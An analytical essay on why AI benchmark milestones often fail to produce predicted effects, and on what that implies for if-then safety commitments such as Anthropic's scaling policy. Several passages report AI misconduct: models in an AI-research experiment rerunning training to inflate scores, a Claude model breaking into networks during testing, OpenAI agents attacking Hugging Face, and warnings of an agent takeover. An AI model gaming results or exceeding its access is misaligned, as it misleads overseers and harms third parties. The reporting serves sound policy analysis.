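By December 2026 nobody had reported the mass attacks by unskilled people that many feared. Restricted access and early patching may have prevented them. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview and developers fixed flaws at record rates, but it is hard to show that attackers would otherwise have used those flaws.

Restricting Mythos Preview cannot have kept its hacking ability scarce for long, because GPT-5.5 matched it within weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. That does not mean attackers could use GPT-5.5's full ability. Companies can put filters and user limits on models they run themselves, but not on downloaded copies. Defenders therefore have until open models catch up to prepare, as The Decoder notes.

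It is probably a coincidence that the NCSC began to see more AI-assisted attacks at about the time open models might have caught up with Mythos Preview. In 2026 AISI estimated that recent open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. With that lag, they would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November. But AISI warned that the estimate might not apply to the recent jump in ability, and the attackers the NCSC described were exploiting familiar weaknesses, which does not require a model that good.

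The harm may instead come later. Criminals need time to adopt new tools, and the deadlines for the more specific forecasts have not passed. In November the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that by 2028 someone would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure, locking up data until the victim pays.

AI-assisted attacks on old weaknesses are already growing despite patching, so this consequence is better described as late than as prevented. For attacks that use newly discovered flaws, prevention is plausible but unproven. Researchers could test it by comparing software whose developers had early access to Mythos Preview with similar software whose developers did not. If early access helped, attackers should exploit fewer new flaws in the first group once open models match Mythos Preview, and the difference should be largest among organisations that install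 fixes quickly.

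## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below lists 17 forecasts about the milestones discussed so far. The delay runs from the date by which the forecaster expected the effect. The last column shows the first point after the test score at which the forecast clearly fell short: ability outside the test, adoption, the direct effect or the net effect.

| Milestone | Predicted consequence | Outcome | Delay so far | Where the chain broke |
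|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer beats the chess champion, 1997 | The winner has general intelligence | Absent | – | Ability outside the test |
| Program beats a top Go player, 2016 | The same | Different in kind | – | Ability outside the test |
| Machine passes a five-minute Turing test, 2025 | General AI about 1.3 years later | Undetermined | – | Unknown |
| Software reads some scans as well as radiologists, from 2017 | Hospitals need few new radiologists by 2021, or 2026 at the latest | Absent | 5 years after the earlier date | Ability outside the test, then adoption |
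| Chatbots pass medical exams, 2023 | Great medical advice, free for everyone, by about 2035 | Undetermined | – | Ability outside the test, for 2024 models |
| Chatbot passes the bar exam, 2023 | Lawyers rely on AI too much | Arrived | None | – |
| Convincing fakes, by 2024 | Fakes sway the 2024 elections | Absent | 2 years | Direct effect |
| AI solves about half of a set of real coding problems, early 2025 | Experienced programmers need 38–39% less time | Late | 1 to 2 years | Ability outside the test |
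| The same | AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | Late | Over 5 months | Adoption |
| The same | Half of entry-level office jobs disappear by 2030 | Undetermined | – | Unknown |
| Translation software matches professionals, 2018 | Less work for translators | Arrived | None (began early) | – |
| Fluent chatbots, 2022 | Fewer customer service jobs by 2034 | Arrived | None | – |
| The same | Students use them for essays within two years | Arrived | None | – |
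| AI can draft research papers | A flood of submissions | Arrived | None | – |
| AI beats most virologists at troubleshooting, 2025 | Novices can make biological weapons | Undetermined | – | Ability outside the test, for 2025 models |
| AI breaks into simulated company networks, 2026 | More cyberattacks by January 2026 | Late | About 8 months | Adoption |
| The same | Mass attacks by unskilled people | Undetermined | – | Adoption or net effect |

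Some of these entries are judgement calls. Few people clearly predicted the harm to translators, for example, and the forecast of more cyberattacks came before the milestone listed beside it. Five forecasts came true, three came true late, three failed, one led to something different and five remain open. None is a clear case of people preventing the predicted outcome. Of the seven that failed, came late or turned out differently, four initially fell short because the system could not do outside the test what people had inferred from its score.

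### Multiplying chances and adding delays

A predicted effect appears only if every step toward it succeeds. If each of the five steps has an 80 percent chance and the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

Once a system has achieved the test score, four steps remain, and the chance of the predicted effect rises to 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. Someone who gives each step an 80 percent chance should still think the effect is more likely to fail than to occur.

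Real steps are rarely independent, because a cheap and reliable product tends to do well at all of them. Suppose that half of all AI products have a 95 percent chance at each step and the other half have a 65 percent chance. The average is still 80 percent, but the chance of completing all five steps is now

(0.95⁵ + 0.65⁵) / 2 ≈ 44%

If each step in a route has an 80 percent chance of success and the steps always succeed or fail together, the whole route also has an 80 percent chance. An effect can also have more than one possible cause. Two independent routes with a 33 percent chance each give a 55 percent chance that at least one works. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a single route can therefore underestimate the chance of the predicted effect.

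The delays between a milestone and its predicted effect add up. If a model takes one year to become reliable outside tests, and companies then take three years to adopt it and another two to reorganise around it, the effect comes six years after the test score. A forecaster who considers only the slowest step will expect it after three. The total is shorter if the steps overlap.

Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap seems to show that researchers expect a very long delay, but it may come partly from the wording, since one question was about tasks and the other about occupations. The median date for full automation was 2164 in the previous survey, so respondents probably did not have a firm view.

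### Tests as cheap stand-ins for work

Hong and colleagues point out that scores can rise faster than economic effects partly because benchmark designers often set the difficulty to show how far new models have advanced beyond old ones, and are less concerned with how the models compare with people.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give a formula for how much a test question helps to distinguish leading models:

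d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty and c is the ability of the best models. The function φ is highest when the two are equal, because a question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, does not help rank them. The last term, z, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the answers have leaked or developers have trained for the test. The formula does not include whether the question resembles paid work, so a benchmark can rank models very well and still be a poor guide to their usefulness.

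Benchmarks also leave out much of what people do at work. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* reports that the AI agent benchmarks in one study together covered 56.5 percent of work activities. The broadest, GDPval, covered 47.8 percent.

This explanation fits the medical exams, the coding problems and the early radiology systems well, but not the fake images and voices of 2024, which were often good enough for their purpose and still did not visibly change the elections. It also doesn't explain why some effects come early. A test of translation quality was a poor guide to translators' jobs, but translators lost work before the software matched them. A poor test makes the effect hard to predict, and whether the effect comes early or late depends on how good the output has to be.

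Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) suggests that the gap may cause only a delay. It describes a "messiness tax", which means that models can handle only a fraction c of the task length in real work that they handle in tests. If c stays constant while the length of tasks doubles every D months, real work lags behind the tests by

D × log₂(1/c) months

With c at one-eighth and a doubling time of six months, the lag is 18 months. If faster progress cuts the doubling time to four months, the lag falls to 12 months. This reasonably explains the coding forecasts, which came true late. It cannot explain chess, because chess programs improved enormously after 1997 and never developed any wider ability.

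### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on what happens after a capability exists. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they distinguish inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products. Each has its own speed limit, so they expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit society's transformation more than the pace of AI progress does.

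Counting users can overstate how much a technology is used. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan cites an estimate that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI but that only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours involved it. If AI makes those hours 25 percent more productive, total output per hour rises by only 0.125 to 0.875 percent. These figures come from the early years of chatbots, and use has grown since, but the same calculation applies to any technology that many people use a little.

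Slow adoption explains why AI did not write 90 percent of code by September 2025, and part of why radiologists kept their jobs. It explains less about the British medical trial, METR's first programming trial and the biology laboratory trial, where researchers gave people the technology directly and found no benefit on each trial's main measure. The first mammography software also failed, even though it spread quickly.

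Adoption can also be fast. Students needed only a web browser to start using ChatGPT.

### How factories adopted electricity

Narayanan compares AI with the electrification of factories, where the technology worked long before it raised productivity much. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. At first, many owners replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shaft and belts. This saved some fuel but left the work much as it was.

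The larger gains came when factory owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft, use lighter buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. This required new buildings, new equipment and managers who knew how to organise production differently. Power stations opened in American cities in the 1880s, but manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

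If AI took as long as electricity did, two to four decades, the large gains would come between about 2042 and 2062, counting from the release of ChatGPT. The weak productivity figures of the past few years are consistent with that timeline, but they are also consistent with AI being useless, so they can't show that the comparison is right.

There are good reasons to think AI will spread faster than electricity did. Companies don't have to rebuild their premises to use software, and many already have the computers and internet connections. AI can also do some of the work of changing a company's systems, as it did when it rewrote Bun in 11 days. But deciding who is responsible for mistakes, retraining staff and redesigning jobs are more like what factory owners had to do, and are much harder to speed up with AI. Electricity is also only one case, and people who want an example of slow change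 have an obvious reason to choose it.

Slow adoption may slow the technology's development. Narayanan argues that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, so developers need people to use their products before they can improve them. His example is self-driving cars, which took decades to develop. The argument is weaker in fields where a model can practise without users, such as mathematics and much of programming.

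### Abilities the models lack

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls a different explanation in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Before he changed his mind about AI in late 2026, he had argued for a year and a half that models were less productive because they lacked basic learning abilities. A new employee makes mistakes, is corrected and gradually becomes useful, whereas a model that cannot learn from experience may perform well on its first day and be no better six months later.

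A benchmark called EBR-bench tests a small part of this ability by having models play a long, complicated board game repeatedly. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* reported that models played reasonably well but improved little or not at all with practice. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* has since reported that three newer models, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, were the first to improve substantially over ten games.

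If the inability to learn was the main obstacle, these models should soon be much more useful at work. The early evidence is mixed. Fable 5.2 did not meet Epoch's standard for employees on any task in November, but the test did not give models months to learn the job. Learning ten board games is also much easier than learning from a year of office work.

Patel's earlier view helps explain why AI slowed down programmers who had spent years on their projects and knew things about them that a model did not. It explains the fall in call-centre employment less well, because that fall began while models still learned little from practice. The view is also hard to disprove, because if models that can learn still have little effect, someone can always name another missing ability. To avoid this, supporters would need to specify in advance which ability matters and what should happen once models have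 it.

### Reactions, motives and demand

People sometimes respond to AI in ways that reduce its effect. Software developers fixed flaws at record rates after Anthropic gave them early access to its best hacking model, which may be one reason unskilled attackers have not caused a wave of break-ins. This explanation is weak for the other cases. Chatbots' refusals to answer election questions could not have stopped cheap fakes, and arXiv's limit on submissions did not end the growth in papers. Reactions can also increase AI's effect, as when South Korea raised its AI funding after AlphaGo's victory.

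Forecasters also misjudged what people wanted. Propagandists already had enough false material and lacked a receptive audience. Doctors ordered more scans when they could get results sooner. Customers accepted translations that professionals considered poor, and many students wanted only a passing grade. Unlike the other explanations, this one covers both effects that came early and effects that never came. But it does not explain the coding and medical trials, where programmers wanted to work faster and participants wanted the right diagnosis, and the tools did not help with either.

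It is also easy to conclude after the event that people did or did not want something. A fairer test would be to ask customers what quality they would accept, and to ask before the software reaches it. In 2008, for example, a company could have offered cheap, rough translations and counted the buyers.

No single explanation covers the whole table, but the best fit is that effects came early when one person could benefit from imperfect output without anyone else's cooperation, as with essays, preprints and many uses of translation. By contrast, a radiology department needs regulators and insurers to cooperate, a programmer on a shared project needs a maintainer to accept the code, and a propagandist needs voters to change their minds.

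Hacking and call centres don't fit this pattern well. Attackers can tolerate many failures and need nobody's permission, yet the rise in attacks that Britain's cyber agency predicted seems to have come late. Call centres need their customers' cooperation, but employment still fell. With 17 cases and several possible explanations, a pattern could easily fit most of the cases by chance. This one will be more credible if it also predicts the results of forecasts that are still open.

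### Selected failures, late arrivals and whole jobs

The table's failures were included because they are famous, so its proportions can't be generalized to all forecasts. This selection affects comparisons between cases less, since the reasons radiologists kept their jobs don't depend on why people remember the radiology forecast. But it weakens the finding that most failures began outside the test, because people tend to remember a system that does very well on a test and poorly at work.

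Another objection is that forecasts that come true late are still right. If every late or open forecast in the table eventually comes true, only four of the 17 will have failed, and Hinton would say that one of those four, about radiologists, is merely early. That is a fair point for someone who wants to know where technology is heading, but late forecasts are less useful for decisions that depend on timing, such as whether to begin a medical career or when to put a safeguard in place.

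The delays in the table seem to be getting shorter, from at least five years for radiology to months for hacking. That would fit a constant messiness tax combined with faster progress, but recent delays would look short even if nothing had changed, because a forecast with a 2025 deadline cannot be more than two years late by December 2026. Researchers will need to wait several years to make a fair comparison.

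The most serious objection is that all these cases involve AI that does part of a job. In August 2026, people who used AI at work still mostly used it for part of a task, according to Epoch AI's polling. An AI that could do a whole job might read the company's manuals, connect itself to the company's software and correct its own mistakes, so employers could adopt it much as they hire a person. oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the effects may well be gradual at first, but that this does not show AI will continue to behave like earlier technologies.

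Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, accepts part of this objection. He thinks his framework holds unless there is a break with the past, such as AI beginning to improve itself, and argues that even then no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. The cases support him where the obstacle is outside the technology. A machine that could do everything a radiologist does would still need approval, and Medicare would still refuse to pay for its readings. But in cases where the obstacle was that AI could do only part of the work, the evidence supports the objection. New companies made up mostly of AI could also compete with old ones without waiting for them to change. The past cases provide little evidence about how quickly that would happen.

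### From mathematics to AI research

One forecast whose outcome is not yet known is a good test of these ideas. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Because AI would then speed up its own development, he expects it to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027.

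Patel's main evidence comes from mathematics. In 2024 models could barely solve high-school competition problems, and by autumn 2026 one had taken 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. A computer can check a proof, so a model can try many ideas and discard those that fail. Patel argues that AI research offers similar checks. One of the most important is how well a model predicts text it did not see in training, which a computer can measure exactly.

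The philosopher Toby Ord says that AI is starting to automate proofs but has shown little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them even less because AI companies mainly want methods that work, whereas mathematicians want to understand why something is true. Patel also cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, two years earlier. If useful ideas often go unused for years, a system that constantly combines known ideas could make rapid progress.

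Slow adoption is unlikely to delay the predicted outcome much, because the companies that build the models also do the research. According to Patel, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26 percent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February. Over the summer, the heaviest 10 percent of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from about $1,000 of use a day to more than $7,000. These figures measure how much the companies use AI, but not how much it speeds up their research.

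METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides better evidence on speed. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the speedup to AI. On a simple reading, the models would have improved 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

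The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. Because the measure consists largely of tasks with clear answers, it could overstate progress on other work, as earlier benchmarks did.

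Patel expects much more than a doubling. He imagines as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which appeared about six years apart. That would require roughly six times the average pace of that period. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. That makes a sixfold pace possible, but not seeing an obstacle at twice the old pace is limited evidence about what happens at six times the old pace.

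The best direct evidence against the forecast is an experiment by Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of AI chip time each and asked them to invent a training method that would match the gains from a recent human invention neither model had seen. Sol achieved 35 percent of those gains on a generous reading, and 15 percent once Owen and Bye allowed for its slower training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

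Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This supports Cindy Wu's criticism, which Patel discusses, that much of the difficulty in AI research is choosing a measure that a model cannot game. Unlike a false proof, which fails the computer's check, a lucky experimental result can pass for a discovery until a person repeats the experiment.

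Patel answers that researchers can use many different measures, such as how quickly a system learns an unfamiliar video game, and that a method that improves all of them is unlikely to be a trick. He also cites a study he commissioned, in which better training data explained more of the progress since 2019 than better model designs did. The data improvements came mainly from filtering data and generating artificial data, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

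Owen and Bye's experiment may also understate the models' ability. It compared them with a successful, published human method, but most human ideas fail too. A good researcher with a single attempt and the same budget might not have matched that method either. The models tested were also no longer the best by the time the results came out. Newer models scored higher but still did not fully match the human method, even though they had probably seen it in training. This suggests that they have trouble carrying out ideas, in addition to coming up with them.

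Narayanan doubts that even complete success at research tasks would lead to the explosion Patel describes. In a September 2026 note, he distinguishes between handing a task to AI, automating that task, automating a whole process, and making faster progress. He points out that AI now writes almost all the code at many companies, yet they release software only moderately faster and still need engineers. He also warns that science as a whole can slow down even as each scientist becomes more productive, especially if scientists use similar models and have similar ideas. In Anthropic's figures, the highest level of automation was still at zero.

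Programming is a useful precedent, but AI companies can measure progress in training a model more directly than a software company can measure whether its customers are better off. AI companies also have fewer outsiders to persuade. Based on the pattern in the table, the first part of Patel's forecast is more likely to come true than the forecasts about radiologists or elections were. The main doubt is whether models can choose good questions and report their results honestly, and the evidence so far is that they often cannot.

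The second part, about every field by 2030, is less likely because it depends on the first part and also on progress in work where few results can be checked automatically. It is also a forecast about ability, so even if it came true on time and AI matched the best doctors, the effect on medicine would still depend on approval, adoption and changes in demand.

Experts still disagree widely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. Repeating Owen and Bye's experiment with the latest models and several methods those models have not seen could narrow the disagreement within a year. If the models matched most of those methods and described their results accurately, Patel's forecast would become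 much more likely. If models still fell far short at the end of 2028, the first part of the forecast would have missed its date.

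## What the cases imply for if-then safety commitments

AI companies have to choose precautions before anyone can score forecasts like Patel's. Many have made if-then commitments, which call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Every such policy depends on a forecast that a particular capability would lead to a particular harm. Several well-known forecasts of that form have failed or come true late.

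### The four parts of a commitment

Karnofsky's 2024 design for if-then commitments consists of a tripwire, tests, safeguards and a delay. He had a personal interest in the subject because he is married to Anthropic's president, and he later led the rewrite of the company's policy.

The tripwire in his main example, advice on making a weapon of mass destruction, is demanding. The model's advice must give a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent, to someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A high score on a biology exam would not be enough to meet this definition, because it describes what a user could achieve.

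The ideal test would have novices try to build and release a weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky lists substitutes. Novices could do similar laboratory work with a harmless organism, as they later did in the Active Site trial. A human expert could also stand in for a future model and advise novices by text message. The messages would show where novices get stuck, and evaluators could then ask real models the same questions.

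The simplest substitute for testing the real task is the usual set of biology questions. These are much easier than the task itself, so Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer, with the company acting once tests suggest that a model is near the tripwire.

The safeguards must reliably stop determined users from getting the dangerous advice and make it very unlikely that terrorists could obtain the model's weights. A company can test the safeguards against users by having experts try to defeat them. If it cannot meet both requirements, it must not release the model or even keep a copy. In practice, it would probably have to pause development when tests first showed that the tripwire was near.

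Karnofsky thought this design could appeal to people who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive. Those who expect them soon get safeguards soon, and those who expect them in decades have to accept little more than testing. But people must still agree on how likely harm is once a model has the capability, and experts on AI's economic effects disagree most about that kind of question.

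He also limited the idea to risks of a few large catastrophes. For harms that build up through many small incidents, he thought it might be better to watch for trouble and react. By that standard, if-then commitments suit biological weapons but not AI-made election ads or invented court citations.

### The argument from weak links

The case against capability thresholds has four premises and a conclusion:

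1. A capability threshold stands in for a harm that has not yet happened.
2. The link between AI capabilities and their predicted effects is often weak.
3. Models will therefore often cross thresholds without causing the harm.
4. Each such crossing wastes effort and makes people less likely to believe the next warning.
5. So companies should not tie safeguards to capability thresholds.

The laboratory trial supports the second premise, because models with expert-level knowledge did not help more novices finish the core tasks. Most of the other cases are weaker evidence about weapons, because their predicted effects depended on many people adopting AI.

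A weak link between thresholds and harm can also mean that the harm comes first, as it did for translators and in the accidental break-in by a Claude model in January 2026. The break-in happened during testing, so a rule that required safeguards only at release would not have covered it. If the link is weak in both directions, companies have as much reason to add earlier precautions as to drop the thresholds.

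Defenders of thresholds can also reject the fourth premise. A tripwire is meant to trip before harm occurs, so even a well-placed one will be crossed without harm. A harmless crossing is therefore not necessarily a mistake, but it does not show that the tripwire is in the right place, because one set far too low would also trip without harm.

Evidence about the later steps can help distinguish a threshold that was set early from one that was mistaken. If novices do better in the laboratory with each generation of models, the threshold was early but concerned a real danger. If their results stay flat for several generations, the company should raise the threshold or drop it. Anthropic downgraded one threshold in 2024. Its first policy had treated a model's ability to replicate and adapt by itself as a reason for stronger safeguards. The company decided that this ability, at the level it had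 originally set, did not require them, and made it a trigger for further tests instead.

Defenders can correctly add that successful safeguards leave no harm to observe, but without evidence of prevention, that argument would excuse any threshold. The full release of GPT-2 tested whether OpenAI's caution had prevented harm, and the result suggested that it had prevented little.

Open models, whose safeguards users can remove, now make a similar check possible. If misuse does not rise after open models pass a threshold, the safeguards on closed models were probably preventing little misuse. Researchers could make this comparison fairly quickly for hacking or fraud, which happen every day, but it could take decades for biological attacks, which are rare.

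### When a rarely needed safeguard pays

The third reply is that the stakes are unequal. A needless safeguard wastes some money and time, while a missing one could allow a catastrophe. Suppose that once a model crosses a threshold there is a 2 percent chance of a loss of 1,000, in any unit, and that safeguards costing 5 would halve that chance. The expected loss they prevent is

0.02 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 10

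At each such crossing, the safeguards are worth twice what they cost, even though 98 out of 100 crossings would be harmless without them. Someone who judged the policy by counting harmless crossings would wrongly conclude that it had failed.

Acting stops paying when the expected loss prevented equals the cost. If p is the chance of the loss, that happens when

p × 1,000 × 0.5 = 5, so p = 1%

The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the cost at 5.

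| Assumption | Expected loss prevented | Worth a cost of 5? |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | Yes |
| The chance of the loss is 1% | 5 | Break-even |
| The chance of the loss is 0.2% | 1 | No |
| The safeguards remove only a tenth of the risk | 2 | No |
| There is only a 30% chance that the model has crossed the threshold | 3 | No |
| The loss would be 10,000 | 100 | Yes |

Under the fifth row's assumption that a model below the threshold poses no risk, the company should act on an uncertain test result whenever it thinks the model is more likely than not to have crossed the threshold.

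The same calculation can include the worry about credibility. With safeguards in place, 99 percent of crossings are harmless. If each harmless crossing causes a loss of trust equal to d, the policy stops being worthwhile when 0.99d exceeds the net gain of 5. The loss from each one would therefore have to be slightly larger than the cost of the safeguards. That could happen if a company announced every crossing as an emergency, but it is less likely if the company explains that it is taking a precaution.

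Nobody knows the real figures, and a large enough imagined loss can justify almost any expense. The calculation is more useful for comparing precautions. Anthropic says its ASL-3 safeguards against biological misuse came at a reasonable cost. If a catastrophe would cost 10,000 times as much as the safeguards, and they would halve its probability, they are worthwhile if the probability without them is above 0.02 percent. A pause of several years would cost far more, so justifying it would require much stronger evidence of danger.

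The calculation also includes everyone's losses, while a company may consider only its own. A company that expected to bear a tenth of the loss would gain 1 from safeguards that cost 5, so it would have no financial reason to adopt them.

Competition weakens the incentive further. Suppose one company's safeguards stop some attackers, but four out of five of them could get the same help from another company's model. The safeguards would then reduce the risk by 10 percent instead of 50, and prevent an expected loss of only 2. If every company adopted the safeguards, the risk would again fall by 50 percent, but every company would have to pay for them.

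### The consensus that did not come

In its February 2026 review, Anthropic recalls hoping that its first policy would push the company to build better safeguards and encourage other companies to adopt similar policies. It also hoped that crossing a threshold would help create agreement about the risks and lead governments to act. By the time models reached the highest thresholds, it hoped, governments would be helping with safeguards that no company could provide alone. These were hopes with no dates attached, so the results do not strictly count as a failed forecast.

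The first two hopes largely came true. Anthropic developed better filters to meet its own standard, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. The hope for consensus mostly failed. Anthropic found the thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Because it could not tell whether its models had crossed the biological weapons threshold, it had a weak case for asking others to act. American policy had also shifted toward competitiveness and growth. The company concluded that government action was not "happening organically as AI becomes more capable or crosses certain thresholds".

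As with student essays and preprints, the effect came quickly where decision-makers needed little cooperation from others. Anthropic could install filters on its own models, but it could not make a government accept an ambiguous test result.

Attitudes changed more in the second half of 2026, and for other reasons. In September, Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet. Neither reason was that a model had crossed a threshold in a company's policy.

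Later that month, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the summer's incidents helped bring it about. The accord left enforcement to the companies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

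### Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic responded to the disappointing results by rewriting its policy in February 2026. The table shows the main changes.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that are not ready in time | Pause, with an exception if competitors were less careful | No general promise to pause |
| Safeguards set in advance | For two levels beyond current models | For the next level only |
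| Protecting model weights from hostile states | Anthropic's own commitment | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required |
| Plans for better safeguards | Broad standards | Specific public goals, which Anthropic may miss |
| Public assessment of overall risk | No regular report | A report every three to six months |

Anthropic's old promise to pause was weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund trace the history of its exception, which in 2023 covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic did not correct the many readers who still thought the promise was binding.

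Karnofsky defends the change partly by arguing that the old promise distorted Anthropic's judgement. If the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause at great cost and, he thinks, with little public benefit. Staff therefore had a strong reason to conclude that the model had not crossed it. He does not believe their decisions were unreasonable, but he felt the pressure himself.

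He also thinks promises work best when they are difficult but achievable. The promise to stop people from tricking Claude into helping with weapons led many departments to cooperate on a problem they might otherwise have neglected. The promise to keep out hostile states was too difficult to have that effect. The research organisation RAND considers the highest security level it defines "currently not possible" and says achieving it will probably require help from national security agencies.

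Karnofsky does not think one company pausing alone would have made up for this. He expects that while the evidence of danger is ambiguous, a company that paused would look alarmist and its competitors would take advantage.

His point about incentives is a good reason not to attach a drastic penalty to a company's verdict on its own model, but it is also a reason to have someone else judge the model. Version 3.0 mostly leaves that judgment to Anthropic. The company must seek outside review only if a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public report omits important information. A later revision also allows the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, to request a review.

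Williams and Freund, writing for the research group GovAI, were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that a report of unacceptable risk would cause less alarm than a pause, and that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports. They suggest that Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises with little downside, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. They also argue that Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if the problem is that acting alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage.

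Other critics object to relying on the companies at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed how to slow down. He asks whether the industry should police itself. Karnofsky agrees that voluntary promises cannot keep the risk low, and wrote in 2024 that regulators should be stricter than companies would be with themselves. The remaining disagreement is about what a company should do while there is no such regulation.

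### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, retains two narrow promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or greatly speed up AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and clearly leads its competitors, it will wait until it can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are as good.

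Anthropic admits that it will often not know enough about other companies to tell whether either case applies. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but that commits it to very little.

Even the definition of "highly capable" has been hard to settle. Anthropic replaced it in February, then revised it in April and again in July. A model now meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling the speed means making two years' normal progress in one. If three times as much computing power and three times more efficient algorithms make a normal year's progress ninefold, a year at double speed would bring roughly

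9 × 9 = 81

times as much. Anthropic adds that AI must be likely to speed up progress even further.

METR's October estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which is almost exactly at this threshold. But the estimate is too uncertain to show whether Anthropic has crossed it. The zone of ambiguity that Anthropic described for biology therefore seems to exist for AI research too.

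### Alternatives to capability thresholds

A company could instead set a limit on risk itself. Leonie Koessler and colleagues proposed such risk thresholds in 2024. They gave the example of a rule that a model must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. The 1 percent break-even point calculated above could serve as such a threshold.

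A risk threshold deals directly with harm, so it avoids the first premise of the argument from weak links. But someone has to estimate the risk, and experts can be badly wrong, as the virologists were about the laboratory trial. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

Incidents could also trigger safeguards, since a real break-in proves that a model can cause one. The Hugging Face attack quickly changed what OpenAI and Anthropic did, and Amodei later told every leading company to act as if the attack had happened to it. This approach works best when small accidents come before large ones, but the first biological attack could already be a catastrophe. Companies also have to notice incidents, and two of the organisations that Claude broke into had not noticed the break-ins.

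Regular risk reports do not depend on a trigger. Anthropic's reports must describe the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic defends a dangerous model partly by arguing that other companies' models are just as dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. A report can describe an uncertain risk as uncertain, so it works better in the zone of ambiguity than a yes-or-no test does, but a bad report does not have to lead to any action.

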